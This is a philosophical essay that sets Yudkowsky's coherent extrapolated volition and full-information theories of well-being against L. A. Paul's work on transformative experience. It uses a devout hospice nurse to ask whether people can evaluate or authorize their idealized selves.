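# Transformative experience and whether people can authorize idealized versions of themselves

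## What extrapolating a person's values would involve

Several theories of what is good for people, and some proposals for how a very capable AI should behave, rest on what a person would want if she knew far more than she does and had thought for far longer. An idealization is a specified improvement of that kind, made to learn what she would then want, and the improved version of her is her idealized self. The hypothetical seems harmless when the improvement is small, as when someone would pick a different train if she knew that hers was not running. Larger improvements are harder to assess. Philosophers who write about transformative experience argue that some changes teach people things they could not have imagined and also alter what they care about, and that nobody can weigh such a change beforehand in the ordinary way. Centuries of added learning might well be such a change. If so,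 people alive now may be in no position to judge the selves whose wishes would guide such an AI, or to let those selves speak for them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a first task for a machine far more capable than its makers. The proposal, known as CEV, starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds, work out what they would want after a set of improvements, and act where the resulting wishes agree.

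The formula, which Yudkowsky himself calls poetic, combines four separate conditions. It describes what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were "more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together".

*Knew more* is the case of the boxes, where we replace a person's false belief with a true one and see how her choice changes. *Thought faster* covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way if she spent another week on the problem. By stipulation, it also covers thinking smarter and even having more neurons. That is a broad range of changes, because extra neurons might greatly change a person whom a week's reflection would leave much the same.

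The clause *were more the people we wished we were* concerns motives. Suppose Fred means to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred overrules his wish to kill Steve, and no new fact about Steve is needed. The clause applies here only because Fred already wants to be different.

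The phrase *had grown up farther together* requires the AI to model people as maturing with others rather than alone, because people form their views by spending time and arguing with other people. As examples of further growing up, Yudkowsky mentions inserting new knowledge, a year of sitting and thinking, and fifty more years of life.

Under the rest of the formula, the AI should act where the extrapolations converge and the wishes support one another. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a muddled preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. The AI should also extrapolate people in whatever way they would wish it to. This raises the separate question of a regress, in which each standard of improvement needs approval from a still better self.

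Yudkowsky's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, is more demanding. He asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together. He also warns that CEV is too complicated a target for the first AI anyone tries to build.

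In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky already uses the term "distance" for how far such improvements might carry someone from her present self. An extrapolated wish is at short distance if the present person would readily agree with it once she heard the explanation, at medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. To show how quickly the distance grows, he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what program Fred would write for an AI. Fred would need years of instruction, different possible Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them.

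Yudkowsky's first answer to the problem was that, as future selves become more distant, their requests to do something should lose weight much faster than their requests not to do something. If distant future selves prized cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people from destroying it. Later in the same essay he made this rule optional, so the starting design does not guarantee that caution.

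### The full-information tradition

Long before this, philosophers idealized people for a different purpose, to explain what a person's good consists in. A person's actual wants are a poor guide to it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A full-information account identifies her good with what she would want, or want herself to want, if she were fully informed.

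The philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out an early version in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this formula, a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick specified "now" because some conduct changes what people are disposed to desire, so a man might live out "the life of a contented pig" and want nothing better. That life would count as good if his later desires set the standard, so the formula uses what he would desire at present, given full foresight. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

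In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton, who acknowledges a debt to Brandt, replaced the question of what a fully informed person wants, because she no longer has the needs of the person she came from. Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88, in a post comparing CEV with these theories, point out that someone going to a film has reason to look up the session times, while her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the harder case of an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self's desire for difficult problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

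Railton first imagines a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with full knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. This idealized person is A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. In another paper, which Shemmer quotes, Railton describes a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. An idealized self in this role is called an ideal advisor. There is a separate dispute about whether any such self could take in all that information and still judge fairly for the person it advises.

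In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help. He can also see how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking them. Taking all this into account, he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. This is a short-distance extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense, since a doctor could explain it to Lonnie in a minute.

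### A nurse and her idealized self

Other cases require much more extrapolation. Suppose a devout hospice nurse prays before each shift and refuses to take part in some procedures. The operators of an AI tell her that, in matters concerning her, it will act on what she would want after several centuries of study, and that this future self may have lost her faith or may hold a stricter one. The self without faith might want the AI to steer the nurse towards the work she now refuses, while the stricter self might want it to get her off the ward altogether. This case involves extrapolating only one person's values, without pooling the wishes of billions of people.

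Shemmer describes a similar case. A person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then thinks the actual person should convert too. The actual person may find that unreasonable even after learning what her better-informed self would want. In the nurse's case, the change could go in either direction.

An idealized self's desires might even depend on what the person happens to read first. Railton suggests that someone could get from A, her actual self, to A+, her idealized self, through a long series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. But this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he concedes is a big "if". A nurse with three centuries to read might end up with different desires depending on whether she spent the first century on the sceptics or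 the mystics.

The case leaves open whether her God exists. If God does exist, the self that has stopped believing is wrong about what matters most to her, however much else it has learned. Otherwise, the stricter self has based even more of its life on her mistaken belief. Even after centuries of study, neither self has the complete knowledge that A+ has, so either could be wrong, and each would probably say that its own studies had removed errors. Anyone who doubts what Fred would want can check by opening the boxes, but the nurse and the operators have no comparable way to check.

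### Defining, estimating and becoming

One might do three things with the nurse's idealized self, and arguments about one of them often do not apply to the others.

One is to define her good by it, so that something is good for her *because* her idealized self would want it for her. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes the corresponding view about right and wrong, which identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a person's present way of deciding. Railton, who is easily misread as defining a person's good this way, says that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes follow from those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed observer would give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth because the physics gives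 it that probability.

Another is to use a model of the idealized self as evidence of her good. Muehlhauser and crazy88 hold that CEV plays this role at the level of the individual. The difference affects which objections matter. A definition has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, so one good counterexample can refute it. An estimate only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, but somebody has to build the model, and this can introduce errors that need not affect a definition. Railton warns that giving a person the information needed to find out her interests may disturb her psychology and so alter what is being studied, much as asking people about their preferences can change their answers. He takes this as a reason for caution, not scepticism. In the nurse's case it is a serious practical problem. If her faith is gone after three centuries, she may have found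 it mistaken, or three centuries of almost anything may have worn it away. Only the first would be evidence about what she should want now.

The two uses are compatible. On Arbital's account, the extrapolation determines what is right, and people can learn about what is right from a trustworthy AI's approximation of that extrapolation.

The remaining possibility is to turn her into that self, which CEV does not require. Yudkowsky describes the target as what would happen if someone reached into a mind and upgraded it, but the AI would only model the outcome. He wants the model to stop short of being a conscious person, and admits that this limit might make it less accurate or even biased. The nurse would go to work the next morning with her faith unchanged, although the AI would have begun to rearrange things around her based on the model's results. Changing her would need a further justification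 even if the idealized self were right about what is good for her, just as Lonnie can take Lonnie-Plus's advice about fluids without becoming him.

### Evaluating and authorizing

The nurse might try to evaluate the self that the AI means to consult, by judging, with reasons, whether its wishes are a good guide for her. She might also try to authorize it, through some act or standing attitude that gives it the right to speak in her name. Being able to do one doesn't mean she can do the other.

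Two neighbours with a boundary dispute can authorize an arbitrator's ruling without being able to evaluate it. They may know the arbitrator's reputation, but they agree to be bound before they know what the ruling will be, and they can do so even if they could not follow the surveying behind it. A juror, by contrast, may see that a retired judge would weigh the evidence better than she can, but she has no power to send him in her place.

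Either pattern could fit the nurse. She might be unable to tell whether three centuries would leave her wiser or merely different, but still sign the operators' form, as people do when they authorize a sister to make their medical decisions. Or she might understand the stricter faith very well because she has known people who lived by it, and think it better than her own, but still believe that another self can't settle her religious commitments for her.

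Yudkowsky also treats the two matters differently. He could accept handing the world to a volition he found incomprehensible if there were a comprehensible reason to, so he is willing to authorize a result he cannot evaluate. Yet he denies that a CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. This protects the nurse's right to keep her beliefs, but leaves open whether an AI may act in her name on wishes she rejects. Whether living people should have to ratify the outcome first is a further question.

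His rule for friends is stricter. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks an AI calls for different precautions. The nurse could end the matter by saying no under the rule for friends, but under CEV her later self's predictable horror could outweigh her refusal.

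## Transformative experience and the argument against choosing it rationally

To judge whether her later selves are a good guide, the nurse would have to weigh a change she has not experienced. Doubts about weighing such changes come mainly from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who has raised them since at least 2013, most fully in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Most of her examples are far more familiar than centuries of study, and the best known is having a child.

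### Epistemic and personal transformation

Someone who has never eaten durian can read that it smells of dead rats, or that people either love it or can't stand it, and still have no idea what it tastes like. Crockett's short encyclopedia article *Transformative Experience* (2026) uses this example from Paul to introduce epistemic transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like and they could not have learned this without having it.

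Paul draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about light and colour vision, yet when she first sees something red she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson meant the case to show that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul takes no position on that, and in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) focuses on what Mary cannot work out before she leaves the room. Mary can't tell whether red will thrill or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if somebody assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy at the sight of red. According to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), which Paul wrote with Jeff Sebo, an experience like Mary's also enables a person to imagine and recognize states that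 she could not have imagined before.

An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of who she is. Tasting durian seldom does this, but an ordinary experience can. Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, describes someone five years into a dream job at the CIA who goes to a yoga class to support a friend with Parkinson's. Three months later, this person is staying in the job only until they can afford a yoga studio. The class changed what this person wanted from life, even though most people can imagine a yoga class well enough.

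A transformative experience, in Paul's full sense, is both epistemically and personally transformative. Her main example is parenthood. Paul argues that before the birth, a parent has felt nothing like the attachment, exhaustion and physical upheaval that come with a newborn of her own, and that afterwards she may care less about her career, her partner or her cat. Paul allows that some parents' priorities don't change, but says they can't know this in advance. Paul also considers someone with the chance to become a vampire, who can't imagine a vampire's experiences or predict what her own tastes would be. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes Paul's worry that the new vampire might find chicken blood revolting and crave human blood, which polite vampire society disapproves of.

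Before an epistemic transformation, a person doesn't know how good the new life will be for her. By contrast, before a personal transformation, she may know a good deal about the new life but lack a settled standard for judging it, because she will judge it differently once she has changed. Paul and Sebo note that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have, so the change itself produces a preference in its favour. There is a separate dispute about how much weight to give the earlier and later preferences. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew aims to reformulate decision theory to handle Paul's challenges.

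According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Edna Ullmann-Margalit held in 2006 that big decisions escape rational assessment because they tend to transform the person who makes them. Paul later added the limits of imagination to this concern about changing preferences. Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, credits Paul with being the first to connect the two, but also finds earlier traces of the idea in Sidgwick and Sobel, who were writing about idealization.

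### The argument and a calculation

Under the version of decision theory Paul uses, a person should list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Ordinary people can meet this standard because Paul requires only rough values and probabilities.

She then considers a couple who sit down to decide whether to have a child. They do what books and friends advise and ask themselves what it would be like. Her argument that they cannot choose rationally in this way has four premises:

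1. A rational chooser compares her options by the values and probabilities of their outcomes.
2. In a choice like this one, a large part of an outcome's value is subjective value, which depends on what living it is like for her.
3. She finds out that subjective value by imagining herself in the outcome.
4. She cannot imagine an epistemically transformative outcome before she has lived it.

It follows that she can't rationally value the outcome, and so can't rationally choose it *on the basis of what she thinks it will be like*. She can't rationally reject it on that basis either, so the same problem applies to people who stay childless because they are sure they would hate parenthood. A lucky guess doesn't make the choice rational, because she had no evidence for it when she chose. Paul's argument doesn't make it irrational to choose on other grounds, as people once did when they had children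 because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm.

A small calculation shows how the missing value matters. Suppose a familiar option is worth 2. A new option has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 3 plus an unknown subjective value, *s*, and is otherwise worth 0. Its expected value is

0.6 × (3 + *s*) = 1.8 + 0.6*s*,

which is more than 2 only if *s* is more than one third. If the chooser ignores *s*, the familiar option wins by 2 to 1.8. But if *s* is 1, the new option is worth 2.4, and if *s* is −1, it is worth 1.2. The known values settle nothing until she can say something about *s*, and Paul holds that she cannot place it with any accuracy at all.

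Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, and Paul considers whether these would help. The maximax rule picks the option with the best possible outcome. Here that means comparing 3 + *s* with 2, so applying it still requires knowing *s*. The cautious maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rejects the new option here, because whatever *s* is, that option might yield 0, which is less than 2. But this works only because the example includes a bad outcome of known value. If the new experience were certain to happen, applying maximin would also require comparing 3 + *s* with 2.

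### Whether present preferences are enough

Villiger reports an objection to the first premise from Isaacs (2020) and others, who say that in standard decision theory people choose on their current preferences and don't have to work out how much they value each outcome before they can have preferences. If someone prefers the new option and her preferences are otherwise consistent, she has an *s* above one third in the calculation. The number describes her preference, so she didn't need it to form one. On this view, a transformative choice is just a choice with a great deal of uncertainty.

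Paul anticipated part of this. She accepts that many decision theorists use the theory to assess choices rather than to make them, and says her argument is about how people deliberate and doesn't criticize that use. Villiger illustrates the difference with someone who decides to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. If having a child does maximize her expected utility, her choice is rational under a theory that only assesses choices, even though she made it for no good reason.

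The objection succeeds as a defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help the person who is undecided. She is trying to work out which option to prefer, so she can't yet use a theory that takes her preferences as given. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, points out that the orthodox theory assumes determinate preferences over every possible consequence. Economists have begun to study people whose preferences are indeterminate because they know there are outcomes they can't yet grasp. One of Bykvist's examples is a person who allows for future scientific discoveries but lacks the concepts to describe them. The nurse is in a similar position when she tries to allow for what three centuries of study might teach her.

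### Whether other values can decide

Several philosophers doubt that what an outcome is like to experience matters as much as Paul's second premise requires. Bykvist agrees with Paul that when someone decides whether to try durian, it makes sense to care only about the taste, if the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake. But in big decisions, other things usually are at stake. A war may be unjust, a vampire has to get blood from someone, and a new child will have a life of her own and perhaps descendants. Someone who said she had joined a war to find out how it felt would sound frivolous.

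Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson also describe the sort of person for whom Paul's problem would be real, whom they call a "texture fetishist". A crystal ball could tell a texture fetishist exactly how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, what would happen to his career, how pleasant his days would be and how happy the child would be. He still couldn't assess fatherhood, because he wouldn't know its exact experiential texture. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that nobody is rationally required to become one. According to Villiger, Kauppinen (2015) goes further, treating subjective value as generally irrelevant to these choices and holding that people should look for something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

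Paul replies that even if the other values are known, they may not settle the decision, because the unknown subjective value might be good or bad enough to outweigh them. If the known value of the new outcome in the calculation were 10 instead of 3, the new option would win unless *s* were below about −6.7, but a chooser who knows nothing about *s* can't rule out −7. Paul adds that setting subjective value aside means giving up a central part of how people in affluent modern societies think about such decisions. This point is weaker, since a common way of deciding may still be a poor one.

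The swamping reply proves too much if nothing limits *s*. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary, newly out of her room, gets her first invitation to go on a date, which has a small chance of eventually leading to parenthood. If the value of parenthood could be anything, even that small chance might outweigh everything she knows about the evening, and she couldn't rationally accept or decline. Nearly every decision carries some such chance. Paul has since narrowed her interest to high-stakes choices, but this doesn't explain why we can safely ignore the small chance of a high-stakes outcome when making an ordinary decision.

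She also allows one exception that weakens her argument. She writes that if the Australian tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor might rationally take the money, because it would outweigh the taste, whatever that was. The visitor must therefore know roughly how bad a spread on toast can be before tasting this one. So people can sometimes put limits on *s* in advance, and the dispute is over how far they can do so. They can probably do so less where the change is also personal. Villiger notes that a person who can't foresee her new preferences may lose track of some non-subjective values too. The nurse cares more about what God asks of her than about what a stricter life would feel like, so Kauppinen's advice suits her, but the change may also alter her commitments.

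### Whether testimony can replace imagination

Paul's third premise is that imagination is the way to discover an experience's subjective value. Dougherty and colleagues respond with the example of a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have been in and all say they greatly valued it. Mary, a potential customer, has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it would be rational for her to go in. The same holds for bad experiences. Someone who doesn't know what extreme torture is like can still rationally refuse a couple of dollars to undergo it.

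The closet example separates knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is, which Paul's argument conflates. Someone who hasn't had an experience can learn how good it is from observation as well as testimony. Anyone who watches a dog running around on a beach can see that it is having a good time without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Bykvist reaches a similar conclusion by asking what subjective value is. If an outcome has subjective value because the person will like how it feels, she only needs evidence that she will like it. If some blend of feelings is valuable whether she likes it or not, she can ask people with good judgement, as wine buyers do.

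In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that it can be rational to accept testimony in the Mystery Closet. She replies that people disagree widely about how good real transformative experiences are. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out the calculation. Suppose half of those who chose the new option report an *s* of 2 and the other half an *s* of −1. The average is 0.5, the new option is worth 2.1, and someone who only wants the highest expected value should take it. But the result depends on the proportions. If 60 percent report an *s* of 2, the new option is worth 2.28, but if only 40 percent do, it is worth 1.92, which is less than the alternative.

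So the chooser has to know which people she resembles. Moss (2018), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of childbirth. Suppose half of all women call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't tell which figure applies to her. Paul raises much the same objection to survey data on parents. She suspects that more research would only partly help, because a person would still need self-knowledge that only the experience provides. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about life choices is often sparse or messy, but they reply that this is a familiar problem for anyone who forms beliefs from mixed evidence, even when the experience isn't new.

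Paul has another objection to relying on evidence from other people, which applies however good the evidence is. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy. She reads that parents on average report no greater well-being than other people, and often less, and decides on that basis alone to stay childless. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally has put her own feelings aside. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because Sally wanted a child in the expectation of being happy and has learned something about whether she would be. They argue that a decision can be first-personal either in relying on imagining oneself in the outcome or in aiming to satisfy one's own desires. Only the second seems necessary for the choice to be one's own.

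Bykvist suggests that Paul's example is more convincing if we picture a different Sally, who has no view about having children and stays childless only because a social scientist told her to. This Sally would be handing control of her future to somebody else. The original Sally uses the expert as evidence but still makes the decision herself, as someone might consult a surveyor before agreeing a boundary, so she does not seem to have given up any control.

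The third premise seems to depend more on authenticity than on ignorance. Paul concedes that a person could use the decision-theoretic model if a perfect physical duplicate of her had a child and told her what values to assign. Paul dismisses the case as science fiction with no bearing on ordinary parents. Yet on Villiger's reading, she also holds that a person who miraculously knew an outcome's subjective value without imagining it would still not choose authentically. A faithful model of someone's later self would be quite like the duplicate. If the only objection to its report is that the person didn't imagine the outcome herself, she still has evidence about its value, and Paul needs a separate argument that she should not act on it.

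### Whether imagination comes in degrees

The remaining premise is that the new outcome cannot be imagined. This is plausible for Mary, but Kind (2020) argues that for prospective parents imagining the outcome is only difficult, not impossible. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of her view, a person with a good imagination can first picture an evening of babysitting and gradually scale up to having a child of her own. Whether she succeeds depends on how far she can scale up and how far the experience requires her to. Harman (2015) makes a related point about people who have helped to raise a much younger sibling.

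Ismael thinks that Mary is a poor model for most of life. Someone choosing between Tucson and New York, or deciding whether to marry, has to imagine a life from the inside. This is hard, but the person has some idea of what it would be like. In such cases, a new basic sensation, like the taste of Vegemite, matters less than moods, habits and ways of seeing that build up over years. People can get better at imagining these.

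A rough idea may be enough to make the choice. In the calculation, a person who can place *s* between 0.5 and 2 has reason to take the new option, but one who can only place it between −1 and 2 still cannot tell which option is better. Whether partial imagination helps therefore depends on how close the options are.

Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough of the right experience may already know what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent will not transform her epistemically. Whether an experience is transformative then varies from person to person. This saves the premise, but if any experience that a person can imagine well enough stops counting as transformative for her, it is true by definition that nobody can imagine a transformative experience. The open question is then how many of life's big choices are transformative for the people who face them. Kind's argument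 suggests fewer than Paul supposes. It has least force against changes such as gaining a new sense, where a person may have no similar experience to scale up from.

Imagination can also fail without anyone noticing. Arpaly (2020) blames details that people could imagine but that never occur to them. For example, hardly anybody considers that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. She adds that people who overrate their imaginations tend to ignore testimony that would have corrected them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative.

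### How well people forecast their feelings

If new experiences are harder to imagine, people should be worse at predicting how they will feel about them. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this with existing psychological studies. In a typical study of affective forecasting (predicting one's own feelings), some participants predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or a serious diagnosis. Researchers compare these predictions with reports from other participants after the event has happened. Forecasters usually overestimate how much events will affect them.

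Mathony and Messerli started with 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected for a 2012 meta-analysis. They counted a study as transformative if the event it examined was both epistemically and personally transformative, and as non-transformative if it was neither. They left out studies that asked about the strength of particular emotions instead of general happiness, and studies whose results mixed the two types of event. This left four transformative studies with 926 participants and 44 non-transformative ones with 4,104.

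They measured error with Hedges's *g*, the difference between the average forecast and the average report, divided by the typical spread of the answers. The average error, weighted by sample size, was 0.7057 for transformative events and 0.6969 for the others, both medium-sized. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.486), but that alone can't show that the two figures are equal, so they also ran an equivalence test to check whether any difference was small enough to disregard. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they found that clinical psychologists treat as meaningful, and the difference fell well within it (*p* < 0.001).

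They conclude that being transformative is not what makes an experience hard to imagine, and that Paul's main argument is therefore mistaken if forecasts of happiness fairly measure what she has in mind. In a poster on the same study, Mathony and Messerli suggest why people forecast their happiness no better for familiar events. The same biases may distort both kinds of forecast, and people may misremember the familiar events they draw on.

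The result counts against a strong version of Paul's claim, that people predict their happiness fairly well in ordinary life and much worse when the experience is new. However, the evidence on transformative experiences comes from only four studies. The test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, so it must treat participants, rather than the 48 studies, as its units. It therefore takes little account of how much further transformative studies might differ from those four.

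The measure also describes groups, while Paul's argument is about one person deciding for herself. Most of the studies compare forecasters with different people who went through the event. If half the forecasters expected far too much happiness and half far too little, the averages might match even though every forecast was wrong. Mathony and Messerli used absolute values to stop an overestimate in one study from cancelling an underestimate in another, but errors within a study can still cancel. They also acknowledge that participants may have based their forecasts on general knowledge about how people react, without imagining anything. In that case the studies would support Dougherty and colleagues on the use of outside evidence and would not test Paul's claim about imagination.

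Accurate predictions of happiness don't settle the problem of changing preferences. Suppose a nurse predicts that if she lost her faith, she would rate her happiness at 7 out of 9. She later loses it and gives that rating. Her forecast was exactly right, but when she made it, she may have thought that being contented without God was the worst thing that could happen to her.

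## Which idealizing changes are transformative

An idealization raises this problem for the nurse only if it would change her about as deeply as losing her faith would. Some idealizations wouldn't. Suppose she is about to drink from a glass that she thinks holds water, and the AI can tell that it holds bleach. We can see that she would put the glass down if she knew, without imagining a new kind of life for her. We would have to imagine one to see what she would choose after three centuries of study. Both changes count as idealizations, so it makes sense to apply Paul's two definitions to each kind separately, by asking what the change would do to someone who went through it.

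### Five kinds of idealization

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists many types of idealization, including full information, the ability to imagine the facts vividly, the end point of long reflection or negotiation, and arbitrary amounts of intelligence, willpower or empathy. Five operations cover most of that list and most of the CEV formula.

| Operation | Epistemically transformative? | Personally transformative? |
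|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact | No | Seldom, unless much of a life rests on the fact |
| Vivid acquaintance with other lives | Yes, if they differ enough from her own | Often |
| Thinking faster | Not by itself | Only through what she does with the time |
| Reflecting for centuries | Very probably | Very probably |
| Maturing with others | Depends on the company and the time | Often, over many years |

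Learning about the bleach gives the nurse no new kind of experience, and she still wants water. But a single fact can be personally transformative. A man who has modelled himself on his father may lose his sense of who he is when he learns that his father was an informer.

Vivid acquaintance tends to be epistemically transformative, because it is meant to supply what a description leaves out. How much it teaches depends on where the person starts. The nurse has watched surgeons for years and could probably guess much of what a surgeon's life is like, but she may be no more able to imagine a life in which God has never mattered than Mary was to imagine red before she saw it. Coming to know such a life from the inside would often change how she felt about it too.

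Thinking faster would change a person little by itself, because someone who thinks twice as fast finishes the same thoughts in half the time. But Yudkowsky's clause also allows for extra neurons, and gaining new mental capacities might be more like gaining a new sense, which is among the hardest changes to imagine in advance.

Long reflection can transform a person even if no single step of it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes love in this way. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together a person may find that she could never have imagined the bond or the life she now has. Each year of the nurse's studies might likewise make sense to her in light of the year before, but that doesn't mean she could understand the three-hundredth year now.

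The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, is a modest real-world counterpart to maturing in company. Researchers survey a representative group of people, give them time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which proposes such polls as a standard for judging how AI influences opinion, cites research in which participants gained knowledge and average views often shifted substantially. Polarized groups also moved closer together on complicated policy questions, as distinct from symbolic issues tied to identity. Someone who changes her mind about pensions after a few days of discussion has mostly had some beliefs corrected. The nurse's faith is closer to her identity than a view on pensions is, and decades of growing up with other people would change her more than a few days of discussion.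 How she changed might also depend on whether she spent those decades in a convent or a philosophy department.

### Where correcting beliefs ends

The nurse wants the glass only because she wants water, so the AI can correct her, as it can correct Fred about his boxes, without changing what she ultimately cares about. This suggests that an idealization merely corrects her if her new wish follows from the new fact and what she already cared about, but changes her values if the wish depends on something she has only now come to care about.

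The test is harder to apply to her refusal to take part in some procedures. Suppose that there is no God and that the AI removes her belief in one. If she refuses only because she believes God forbids the procedures, her refusal is like her wish for the glass and disappears with the belief. If she has also come to see a dying body as sacred through years of prayer and nursing, her refusal might remain. She may not know which is true of her, because she has never held one attitude without the other.

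Faith also consists of more than a belief and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Saul on the road to Damascus, whose conversion changed how he lived and who he was as well as what he thought was true. If a model deletes the nurse's belief in God but leaves her love of God, it describes a woman devoted to someone she considers imaginary. Few people who lose their faith stay like that for long. The operators could stop the model there and consult a person who makes little sense, or they could let her motives settle into a new pattern, but the fact that there is no God doesn't determine what that pattern would be.

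On one traditional view, this worry is misplaced because basic preferences never change, and what looks like a change of values is only new information about how to satisfy them. Perhaps the nurse always wanted to live truthfully and has learned that this requires something other than prayer. Every idealization would then be a correction. But a preference general enough to survive both the loss of her faith and its hardening would give the AI almost no basis for choosing which of the two later selves to follow.

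People can also keep reflecting after they have learned all the relevant non-moral facts. Lerner (2018) describes Delilah, who owns a factory farm and knows everything that happens inside it, and argues that she can still rationally engage in moral inquiry. An AI that extrapolates her inquiry may be correcting her beliefs if there are moral facts, but if there are none, it is working out how her values would develop. The nurse could be in the same position if she knew every medical detail of the procedures she refuses. The operators then couldn't say whether they had corrected her or changed her without taking a position on whether there are moral facts.

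Full-information theories can't avoid the difficulty by perfecting a person's knowledge while holding her motives completely fixed. A desire passes Brandt's test if it survives vivid exposure to the facts, so if desires could not change, every desire would pass. The theories must therefore let motives change in response to information, but not in response to anything else.

It is easiest to add information without changing a person's motives when she can learn it without having the experience herself. A woman can know that she would crave cigarettes if she took up smoking, and this gives her no reason to start. Similarly, a model of the nurse could record that life as a sceptic would end her wish to pray, without losing the wish itself. Her motives would stay in place, but the model would know only as much about the sceptic's life as Mary knew about red before she left her room. To know that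 life as the sceptic does, the model would have to respond to the world as the sceptic does, and those responses are partly a matter of what a person cares about. So the more vividly the model knows the sceptic's life, the less plausible it is that the nurse's motives stay fixed.

### What a new sensibility can cost

Someone who has lived both as a believer and as a sceptic seems better placed to compare the two lives than someone who has lived only one, provided she keeps her knowledge of the earlier life. A change in her sensibility, her settled way of responding emotionally to things, may take away some of that knowledge.

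Memory is one weak point, because people partly reconstruct their past feelings from how they now judge the events. In studies by Levine and colleagues, people recalled their feelings less accurately the more their judgements of the event had changed, and the errors seemed to grow over time. They rarely misremembered whether a feeling had been pleasant or unpleasant, but they did misremember how strong it was.

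A person can suffer a more serious loss even with a perfect memory. Being awed by something involves seeing it as worthy of awe. A man who loved bullfighting as a boy and now thinks it cruel may remember his excitement exactly, but when he watches a bullfight today, he sees an animal in pain and can no longer see the spectacle as magnificent.

The nurse's faithless self might be in his position. It could remember and highly value the calm that came with prayer before a shift. But she prays because she believes she is speaking to someone who deserves it, not in order to be calm. A self that can't see prayer this way may leave out what mattered most when it estimates what she has given up. The stricter self could be just as poor a judge of the tolerance she now shows to colleagues who perform the procedures she refuses.

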